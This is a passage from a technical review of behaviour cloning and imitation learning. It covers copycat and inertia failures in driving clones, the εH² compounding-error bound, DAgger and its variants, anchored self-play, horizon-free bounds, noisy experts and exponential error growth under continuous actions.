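| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
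| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The adversary improved the clone's performance on every task without further contact with the expert or the environment, though only slightly on Humanoid. It also made the clone worse at predicting the expert. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the penalty K had more than ten times the held-out error of the ordinary two-observation clone but received more than twice the reward (683 against 293), so choosing the policy with the lower held-out error would have meant choosing the worse one.

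The improvement was not significant when the policies had to work from images. For that case, Wen and colleagues later proposed a simpler method, which trains a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, then gives more weight to the recorded steps where it fails, such as when a driver pulls away from a traffic light. In the 95% example, giving those steps 19 times the weight would make steps where the action changes count as much as steps where it repeats, and a policy that always repeats the previous action would score only 50%. Wen and colleagues report consistent improvements over every method they compared it with, on three image-based robot tasks and in a driving simulator. Swamy and colleagues prove that avoiding the problem in general requires interaction with the environment, so they doubt that remedies of this kind can have strong guarantees.

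### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the same failure in a clone with no history. Its inputs were one image, the car's speed and a route command. It needed the speed to judge when to brake or accelerate. But in the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed still at the next moment, so the clone learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. They call this the *inertia problem*.

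They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they added training data. They had 100 hours of driving, but in most conditions the best policies came from 10 hours. Most of the additional driving was similar to what they already had, so the rare moments of pulling away did not make up a larger share of the data.

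To reduce the problem, they trained the network both to drive and to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a traffic light, instead of relying on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck.

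### Wrong causes or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal explanation. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the supposed hidden common cause was the previous state and action, which the learner could observe. Ordinary cloning would therefore learn the right response if it had unlimited data covering every situation. On this view, the failure comes from limited data or an inadequate model. The learner relies on a feature that predicts the expert well, but its own actions then change that feature, which causes the usual distribution shift. For example, a driving policy that brakes by mistake receives "braking" as its last action and brakes again.

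They support this with results on seven standard control tasks, where plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert in nearly every case. They also say that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated some earlier experiments in which it had done badly, using better optimisation and different networks. But the learner sees the full state in the seven standard tasks, so we can learn little from them about cloning from partial observations.

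The remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem is distribution shift, the learner does not need to find the true causes. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to see which situations the learner reaches, then giving more weight to demonstrations of those situations. This requires no further help from the expert, but the expert must have visited those situations at least occasionally. They could not show a benefit on the standard tasks because plain cloning left almost no room for improvement.

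Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would do harm even with unlimited data, so the two sides agree about the boxes and levers. They disagree about cases where the learner could in principle see everything it needs. The stopped cars do not clearly belong to either group. The expert in that example was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the clone had to judge those positions from one image. The recordings also had little variety, which fits the distribution-shift account.

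Recent work has not settled the matter. In OCBench, a 2026 test described in a later section, history again lowered the loss but hurt performance. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which part of a network can reproduce a term of its training target exactly by copying its input. More data cannot fix this, because the shortcut solves the imitation problem perfectly.

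The same paper groups the stopped-car and copycat problems with robot policies that depend on the camera's viewpoint or ignore their instructions. Each problem has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The only general remedy the paper lists is DAgger, which requires a lot of extra labelling by the expert.

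## How small errors compound, and correction by the expert

DAgger grew out of a theoretical result about how a clone's small errors compound once it acts on its own. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting task loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. If a clone disagrees with its expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over H steps can exceed the expert's by up to εH².

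### The proof

The analysis here uses costs instead of rewards. Let C(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. For the motorway car, a step might have a cost of 1 if the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise. The analysis assumes the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert at step t of the expert's own run, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the H steps.

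1. Imagine the expert and the clone each driving a copy of the car from the same start, with the same traffic and the same gusts of wind.
2. As long as they have chosen the same actions, the two cars are in the same situation. Their first disagreement therefore happens in a situation the expert reached, where the error rates ε_t apply.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of any disagreement during the run is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_H, which equals εH.
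4. If they never disagree, the two runs cost the same. If they do, the clone's run costs at most H more, since no step costs more than 1.

Multiplying the probability by the largest possible cost gives

$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \varepsilon H \cdot H \;=\; \varepsilon H^2.$$

Syed and Schapire use essentially this argument in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. Since the total loss over a run is at most H, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH².

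One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake then affects. If a task is graded only once, as a success or failure at the end, the second factor disappears. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to this case and derives a bound proportional to εH.

The proof also assumes a deterministic expert. Syed and Schapire allow an expert that chooses at random, and their general bound for a deterministic clone is 2√ε H², which is 20 times larger at ε = 0.01. Error rate is a poor measure for such an expert. In their example, an optimal expert tosses a coin between two equally good actions, and a deterministic clone that always picks one of them disagrees with the expert half the time but is also optimal.

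### What the bound means in numbers

Suppose the clone has the same 1% chance of a first mistake at every step, a run has 100 steps, and every step from the first mistake onwards is bad. Step t is then bad with probability 1 − 0.99^t, so the expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1 - 0.99^{t}\big) \;=\; 100 - 99\,\big(1 - 0.99^{100}\big) \;\approx\; 37.$$

If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 1. The table gives the same calculation for other values. The last row represents one minute of driving at 20 decisions a second.

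| Error rate ε | Steps H | Bad steps if errors do not spread | Bad steps with no recovery | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 502 | 1,200 |

With a constant error rate, the cost is at most about half of εH², because the first mistake comes on average partway through the run. Mistakes can also cancel out. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item of a yes/no sequence from its previous prediction, and a second mistake undoes the first. His formula gives about 29 expected mistakes for ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, and for small ε the number still grows with the square of the sequence's length.

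### A process that reaches the bound

The full εH² occurs when all the mistakes fall on the first step. Take a process with three states: a fork, a good road and a bad road. Every run starts at the fork, where going left leads to the good road and going right leads to the bad road. Neither road has an exit. Each step on the bad road incurs a penalty of 1, and steps on the good road incur none. The choice at the fork counts as the first step on the chosen road. The expert always goes left.

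Suppose a clone turns right at the fork 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect. In a run of H = 100 steps, the expert is at the fork only once, so the clone's average error rate on the expert's situations is ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001. The clone's expected number of bad steps per run is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals εH². A clone that always turned right would still match the expert in 99% of the expert's situations, but every step of every run would be bad.

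In Ross and Bagnell's own example, the clone's cost is (1 − εH)C(π*) + εH², the same as if it ruined the whole run with probability εH and otherwise did as well as the expert. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a process with the same structure, one start state and two states the agent cannot leave, for tasks in which later rewards count less.

These examples show that a low error rate does not guarantee good performance on the task, but not that the task is hard to learn, since a single demonstration shows the right turn at the fork. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, make the same point about Ross and Bagnell's example.

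### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's first remedies changed gradually from the expert's policy to the learner's. One trained a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long runs. The other, SMILe, built up a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, replaced these in the paper by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell, and produces a single deterministic policy:

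1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings, as in ordinary cloning.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of these situations.
4. Add the new pairs of situation and expert action to all the earlier data, and train the next policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

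In step 2, the expert can also take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks each round. This prevents a poor early policy from filling the data with situations a better one would never reach.

Each retraining changes the policy and therefore the situations it meets, so the newest labels always cover the previous policy's mistakes. Ross and colleagues address this by treating training as a game with many rounds. In each round, the algorithm chooses a policy and then receives that policy's loss on the situations it caused. The *regret* is the difference between the average of these losses and the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far makes the regret shrink towards zero, provided the loss function is strongly convex. At least one of the policies must then do nearly as well on its own situations as the best single policy does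 on all the situations collected.

### Recoverability

A low error rate on the learner's own situations gives a different bound. To derive it, let the learner drive for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. With t = 0 this is the expert's run, and with t = H it is the learner's. Raising t by one gives the learner one more decision, in a situation the learner brought about, after which the expert takes over. If the learner chooses the expert's action there, nothing changes. If it doesn't, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. Each of the H increases in t therefore adds at most u times the probability of a disagreement, so

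$$C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon H,$$

where ε is now the average error rate on the learner's situations.

The number u measures *recoverability*. Suppose a driver can always bring a straying car back into its lane within two seconds, or 40 steps, so u is 40. Over a minute of driving with ε = 0.001, the bound is 40 × 0.001 × 1,200, or 48 bad steps, whereas the cloning bound for the same error rate allows all 1,200 steps to be bad. If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u is as large as H and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

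This bound does not apply to cloning, even when the expert could easily recover, because a low error rate in the expert's situations is weak evidence of how the clone will act once it has strayed. The two values of ε may also differ, since DAgger's policy has to match the expert in a wider range of situations and its lowest achievable error may therefore be higher. Rajaraman and colleagues also warn that regret-based guarantees depend on the loss of the best policy in hindsight, which is hard to evaluate.

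In the worst case, asking the expert does not help. Suppose there are S states, N demonstrations and H steps in a run. At each step, the learner has a chance of about S/N of being in a state where it never saw the expert act, and a wrong guess there ruins the rest of the run. By step t, the chance of having gone wrong is about St/N, and adding this up over the run gives a shortfall in reward of order SH²/N. No algorithm can beat this in general, even if it queries the expert interactively, and behaviour cloning already achieves it when the expert is deterministic. If the learner knows in advance how the world responds to actions, it can plan its own way back, and the shortfall drops to order SH^{3/2}/N. The next section covers an analysis based on log loss that revises the quadratic bound itself.

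Small errors often do much less harm in real tasks. If one decision in a thousand had been a fatal mistake, about 70% of the runs of Kieto's simulated car would have ended within a minute, yet it drove for hours. Spencer and colleagues describe a middle case, in which the expert at least sometimes visits every situation the clone reaches. If no situation is more than C times as common in the clone's runs as in the expert's, cloning has a bound of CuεH, which grows only linearly with the horizon. They speculate that many practical problems are like this. They consider an interactive expert unavoidable when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy exactly and the learner's mistakes lead to situations the expert never visits.

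### The kart and Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart at fixed speed around a floating track that it could fall off at any point. The policy was a linear formula that computed a steering angle from the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image five times a second. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human driver's laps were nearly all alike and included few recoveries from the edge of the track. SMILe's policy still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

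In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. The learner received a description of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and the score was the average distance Mario covered before dying, finishing or running out of time. DAgger reached 2,980 when the learner took all the actions after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert took a share that halved every round. The cloned Mario's distance stopped improving well below this as more recordings were added. It often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get over one from right beside it.

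Both policies were linear and probably could not have matched their experts everywhere, which is the case where the theory predicts the most benefit from interaction. In a third test, the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Errors had less room to compound because each guess affected only a small part of the next input and left the image of the next letter unchanged. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger.

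### The costs, and two ways to reduce them

A planning program can easily label a hundred thousand situations for DAgger, but a human expert has to stay available through every round of training.

The labels are also hard for a person to give. When people steer, they see the effect of each movement and adjust the next one. A DAgger labeller turns a wheel that doesn't control the car, which follows the learner's commands instead. Spencer and colleagues describe this as cognitively demanding, since the person must respond quickly but gets no feedback from the controls. The learner must also be allowed to make mistakes, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous on a motorway.

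In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the policy drives while a person watches, takes over when the situation looks dangerous, and hands control back once it is safe. Training uses the actions the person took while in control. These are ordinary driving actions, made with normal feedback, and they start where the policy got into trouble. But the person must notice the trouble in time, and the situations just before the takeover get no labels. DAgger's guarantee depends on labels from everywhere the learner goes, so it doesn't carry over directly.

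DART, introduced in 2017, collects corrections from the expert without giving the flawed policy control of the car. It adds random noise to the controls while the expert drives and records the expert's intended actions. The noise pushes the car off its line and the expert steers back, so the recordings include recoveries. DART sets the amount of noise to resemble the learner's errors. Pomerleau's shifted images gave ALVINN similar examples without disturbing the van. With DART, the expert must cope with the disturbances, and the noise will not reproduce the learner's systematic mistakes, such as confusing an exit lane with a through lane.

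Robotics researchers still use expert correction after cloning. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released 3,553 hours of recordings of people remotely operating two-armed robots. They write that cloning may be enough for simple tasks, but that more complex skills need further work, such as fine-tuning with DAgger. They compared six network designs, each trained on 7,000 hours of internal data. The best design for each task fully completed 73.5% of attempts to throw bottles into a bin, but only 2% of attempts to turn mugs upright. The comparison doesn't show how many failures came from compounding errors.

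Other causes can matter more than compounding errors. Robots often carry out several predicted actions before looking again, and the usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. If so, training against compounding errors should make this practice less useful. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this with HG-DAgger in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. On a simulated task of screwing a leg onto a table, HG-DAgger reduced the benefit of the practice much less than switching to demonstrations from an expert that acted only on what it could currently observe. Their policies had at least 200 demonstrations per task, and they suspect that compounding errors play a larger part when data are scarce.

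### Driving without a live expert

*Closed-loop fine-tuning* is one way to train a driving policy on the situations its own actions lead to, without an expert present to correct it. The cloned policy drives in a simulator, starting from a recorded scene, and at each step it is trained to choose the action that would bring it back towards the human driver's route. The recording replaces the expert, much as geometry did for Pomerleau. This works only while the policy stays close enough to the recorded route that returning to it makes sense.

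Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning for most of the training in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulated scene and learn from reward, here +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policy constantly learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, but self-play alone doesn't make it drive as people do. It may learn to drive through narrow gaps, and with such a simple reward it could even learn to drive in reverse.

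To prevent this, Cornelisse and colleagues first clone a small amount of human driving with log loss. They then freeze the clone, called the *anchor*, and train a new policy from scratch by self-play with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

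The first term is the reinforcement learning loss, τ is the anchor, and λ sets how strongly the policy is tied to it. The observations o come from the new policy's own runs, as in DAgger, but a frozen clone replaces the live expert. On-policy distillation of language models, covered in a later section, works similarly. The anchor is unreliable in situations not covered by the few recordings it was trained on, so there the reward has to correct the policy.

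Training used 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. In the test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. The table gives the share of scenes in which the policy caused a collision. The comparison method, SMART, is a traffic model trained by imitation and then fine-tuned in closed loop.

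| Human driving data | Imitation with closed-loop fine-tuning | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Anchored self-play with 30 minutes of human driving data caused fewer than half as many collisions as the imitation method with 52 days. More human data made no clear difference after that, since the last three self-play results are within each other's margins of error. The imitation method had already been modified to reduce compounding errors. A pure clone would probably do worse, but these figures do not measure by how much.

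Some results were worse with the anchor. With 30 minutes of data, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for self-play without an anchor. With only 10 minutes, the total collision rate, including collisions caused by others, was 3.9%, compared with 2.7% without human data.

The 30 minutes also don't include everything the method takes from human driving, because self-play used maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recorded scenes. The policies received the positions of nearby road users directly instead of working them out from camera images. The recorded drivers in the test could not brake or swerve in response to the car.

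## When cloning matches interactive learning and when it fails exponentially

The εH² bound shows how much damage a clone's error rate can do, but not how low that rate will be after training on n demonstrations. Foster and colleagues analysed both questions together for log loss. They found that, under some assumptions, a clone needs no more demonstrations for long runs than for short ones, and that interaction with the expert cannot improve on this in general. Two later papers describe settings in which cloning needs exponentially more data or makes exponentially larger errors, one where the expert makes mistakes and one where the actions are continuous.

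### Counting runs instead of steps

Suppose the learner picks its policy from a finite set Π that contains the expert's policy. Minimising log loss selects the policy under which the n recorded runs are most probable, so each run counts as one draw from a distribution over whole runs. Foster and colleagues measure how far the clone's distribution over runs, Q, is from the expert's, P, by the *squared Hellinger distance*:

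$$D^2(P,Q) \;=\; \sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no run in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy satisfies

$$D^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The horizon does not appear. This is a standard result about maximum likelihood, with a short proof:

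1. Take any policy in Π, and let Q be its distribution over runs. For a run τ drawn from the expert, the average of √(Q(τ)/P(τ)) is 1 − D²/2.
2. For n independent runs, the average of the product of these square roots is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).
3. A non-negative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of |Π|/δ with probability at most δ/|Π|. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π has a product of at most (|Π|/δ) e^(−nD²/2).
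4. The selected policy makes the recordings at least as probable as the expert's own policy does, so its product is at least 1. Therefore 1 ≤ (|Π|/δ) e^(−nD²/2), and solving for D² gives the bound.

The distance then limits the loss of reward. Assume a deterministic expert, and let q be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once during a run. Runs with a departure have probability zero under the expert, so they alone contribute q to D², and q is at most D². If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, a departure costs at most R. The shortfall is therefore at most Rq, which gives

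$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Foster and colleagues prove the same bound with a larger constant. Distribution shift does no harm here because q is the same whether the clone drives or the expert drives while we record what the clone would do at each step. In both cases, 1 − q is the total probability of the runs on which the two agree at every step.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the clone departs from the expert in at most 3.4% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

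The quadratic bound is still correct for a given error rate, and the clone from the last section that took the bad road 10% of the time reaches it. But training would quickly rule out such a clone. If the expert goes left in each of 100 demonstrations, this clone gives them a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, compared with 1 for a clone that always goes left.

### What the bound assumes

The size of the policy set must not grow with the horizon. This is reasonable if the same network chooses the action at every step. If each step has its own policy, the number of possible combinations multiplies with each step, so log |Π| grows in proportion to H. The table shows how the shortfall scales in each case, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where d is log |Π| and d₁ is the same quantity for a single step's policy.

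| Largest total reward | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate policy per step | Stochastic expert, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, whatever the horizon | Rd/n | HRd₁/n | R√(d/n) |
| H, or 1 per step | Hd/n | H²d₁/n | H√(d/n) |

The H² entry is the quadratic worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues proved. DAgger can help in that column because it replaces one factor of H with the loss from a single recoverable mistake. With shared parameters, no interactive method can beat the cloning bound for every policy set, even if every mistake is easy to recover from.

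To see why, suppose that each trip has a 1 in n chance of being entirely in snow, that the learner does not know which of two ways to drive in snow is right, and that the wrong way incurs a loss of 1 at every step. Whether the expert or the learner drives, the chance that n training trips include no snow is about 37%. An interactive expert cannot help in that case, because it can label only the roads the car reaches. The learner then has to guess, so its expected loss is of order H/n.

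A stochastic expert takes more data to copy. A learner estimating how often someone turns left needs about four times as much data to halve its error, whereas doubling the data halves the bound for a deterministic expert. If σ² is the variance in total reward that comes from the expert's random choices, the bound is roughly √(σ²d/n) + Rd/n. An expert who chooses at random between two equally good lanes has σ² = 0 and is as easy to match in reward as a deterministic one, up to logarithmic factors. Interaction does not, in general, remove the first term, which shrinks more slowly than the second as n grows.

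The set Π must also contain the expert. If it doesn't, the result depends on how one measures the mismatch. When the best policy in Π still errs on a fraction ε of steps, the loss can again be as large as RHε. Foster and colleagues recover a horizon-free bound only under a stricter condition, which limits the mismatch between distributions over whole runs.

Foster and colleagues also give examples where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action can correct any first action. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction in a handful of episodes. In another, a learner can immediately find out which of two policies the expert follows by deliberately going to a state the expert never visits. Cloning and ordinary DAgger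 both miss this information. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, and expect interaction to help in practice in ways the theory does not yet describe.

### Longer runs in practice

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts with networks of the same design and varied the horizon. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was about 1 at every horizon.

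In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, the clone's shortfall was about the same for runs of 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

The other two tasks fitted less neatly. When a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the shortfall clearly increased with length, and in a simple driving game it rose slightly. Foster and colleagues attribute both results to the difficulty of the task, since closing more brackets takes a more complex policy and so a larger Π. The expert networks' weights did grow with the horizon, sharply for brackets and mildly for driving, but their size is only a rough measure of complexity. Longer tasks can still be harder to learn under the bound, because they may need a more complex policy, but length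 adds no further penalty.

### Experts who make mistakes

Foster and colleagues judge a clone against whatever policy produced the recordings, including its mistakes. Often the aim is to match what the expert would have done without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model such an expert as

$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) \;=\; (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

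At each step, the action comes from the error-free policy π* with probability 1 − η, and from a noise distribution ν otherwise. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed to match π* to a given accuracy grows as

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}.$$

With a 5% error rate, this factor is about 187 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. It stays close to 1 only if η is well below 1/H, so that most runs contain no mistake. These figures apply even when the learner knows η and ν exactly and corrects for them. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method avoids the exponential growth.

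The worst case is a task where one mistake makes the rest of the run useless for training. In a long calculation, for example, a wrong intermediate result can make every later step meaningless. At η = 0.05, only about one run in 169 gets through 100 steps without an error, so very few recordings show what to do near the end.

Not all mistakes have this effect. In pole balancing, Chambers and Michie's program averaged out its trainer's errors. The trainer usually caught the pole after a wrong push and carried on, so the recording returned to useful situations.

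Interaction removes the exponential factor because the learner's actions, rather than the expert's, determine what happens next, so a wrong label at step 10 doesn't affect step 11. Every situation the learner reaches gets a label that is correct at least 95% of the time, and the learner can average over many labels. For a deterministic expert, the noise then multiplies the remaining error by about (1 − η)⁻², or 1.11 in the example, instead of 187.

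The interactive algorithm NAIL uses this idea:

1. Give every policy in Π the same weight.
2. Do a run with the weighted mixture of policies.
3. Ask the noisy expert for an action in each situation the run reached.
4. Compute how probable these labels would be under each policy if it made mistakes at the same rate as the expert. Multiply each policy's weight by this probability raised to the power 1/H.
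5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n rounds, then return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

NAIL needs on the order of H² log |Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds to come within ε of the error-free expert in Hellinger distance. This is polynomial in H but can be large. For η = 0.05, H = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is several hundred times the figure for offline cloning, ignoring the constants that both bounds leave out. With the same η and ε, NAIL's guarantee becomes better only beyond about 260 steps.

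A variant called NAILGUN has a much stronger guarantee for deterministic experts. It needs on the order of log |Π| / ε rounds, regardless of the horizon, and does not require η or ν as inputs. The guarantee assumes that the error rate is limited and that the noise does not concentrate too heavily on one wrong action, or the learner could mistake a repeated error for the expert's intended action.

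### Adding up with a bad teacher

Sriraman and colleagues tested a practical version of the idea on language models. The student writes a response by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in that response, the teacher then supplies its own choice of token or a score, and the student trains on these labels. Standard on-policy distillation works similarly, but samples the student's text at random.

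In the first task, a small model adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down each running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 0.3% of its solutions had no errors. A student trained by ordinary cloning on three million of the teacher's solutions learned nothing useful. Two versions of the new method reached perfect accuracy, while two versions of standard on-policy distillation failed. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest, which is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theory.

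Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in this test was about as unfavourable to cloning as possible. With shorter sums and lower error rates, a little noise sometimes helped the clone, probably because the training data then covered a wider range of situations.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with about 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. The teacher solved 60% of the problems when sampled at a normal temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). At a very high temperature, it solved none and often wrote meaningless characters. With the normal-temperature teacher, all the interactive methods learned substantially more than cloning did, and the best reached about 40%. With the high-temperature teacher, cloning left the student below its initial score of 9%, while at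 least one version of the new method raised the score above 9%. The paper's main text reports this improvement for only one version, but its appendix reports it for both.

The student was much smaller than the better teacher and may have been unable to represent its policy, which would violate Foster and colleagues' assumption that Π contains the expert. Noise is therefore probably not the main reason for the results with that teacher.

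### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor command can take any value in a range, so a clone is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these tiny errors can grow exponentially even if the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away.

They require stability in a strong sense. If two copies of the system start in different states x and x′ and receive different actions u and u′, then for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1,

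$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|.$$

Earlier differences between trajectories shrink by a factor of ρ at every step, both when the system runs on its own and when the expert controls it. The expert is also smooth and deterministic.

Even so, in some families of tasks a learner can predict the expert's actions with a small average error ε on the demonstrations, yet have an error of at least about 1.05^H × ε, up to a fixed limit, in a rollout of H steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This holds for every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, varies smoothly with it, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state.

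The proof centres on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two state variables, x and y, and two controls, u and v. With one choice of the parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, the systems and their experts are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
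| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems settle to zero if left alone, and both experts bring x to zero in one step. Suppose that x is zero throughout the demonstrations. Both experts then choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, and y shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step in both systems. A learner therefore can't tell from the demonstrations which system produced them.

A clone must copy the response to y but guess the response to x. Let its control be u = ax − 0.6y. In system A, x is then multiplied by 1.4 + a at each step, so it shrinks only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4. In system B the factor is a − 0.9, so a must lie between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the magnitude of x grow by 15% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after 50 steps.

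System A is stable on its own because x and y influence each other. The copied term −0.6y cancels the influence of y on x, and without that influence x grows. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would fail to imitate the expert. In a simulation of the full construction, random actions kept the error lower than any learned policy did.

The initial error in x comes from runs that start in a separate region, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can fit only approximately. After one step, the expert lands exactly on x = 0, and the clone lands slightly to one side.

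### Ways around the lower bound

The clone could avoid this problem by giving up one of the properties that make a policy simple. It could use a = −1.4 on odd steps and a = 0.9 on even steps. One of the two sends x to zero in the true system, so the error grows by a factor of at most 2.3 and disappears within two steps. Choosing between the two at random at each step also works in most runs. The chance that x is still nonzero halves with each step, although x keeps growing in the remaining runs. A policy with memory could use the response of x to identify which system it is in.

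These tricks work for this construction but not in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, errors can grow as fast as 2^H for any offline method and any kind of policy.

They also prove that if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path, the error of ordinary cloning with a smooth policy grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the example, a few recordings with x slightly away from zero would reveal which expert the clone is copying.

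Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use these observations to derive guarantees for two common robotics practices.

The first practice is to carry out an action chunk without looking again. This helps if the system is stable on its own. During the chunk, the clone cannot react wrongly to its own drift, so the drift fades. Suppose each new look at the state can multiply an existing error by up to K, and the error then fades by a factor of ρ per step. Over a chunk of ℓ steps the error changes by at most Kρ^ℓ, which is less than 1 if

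$$\ell \;>\; \frac{\log K}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

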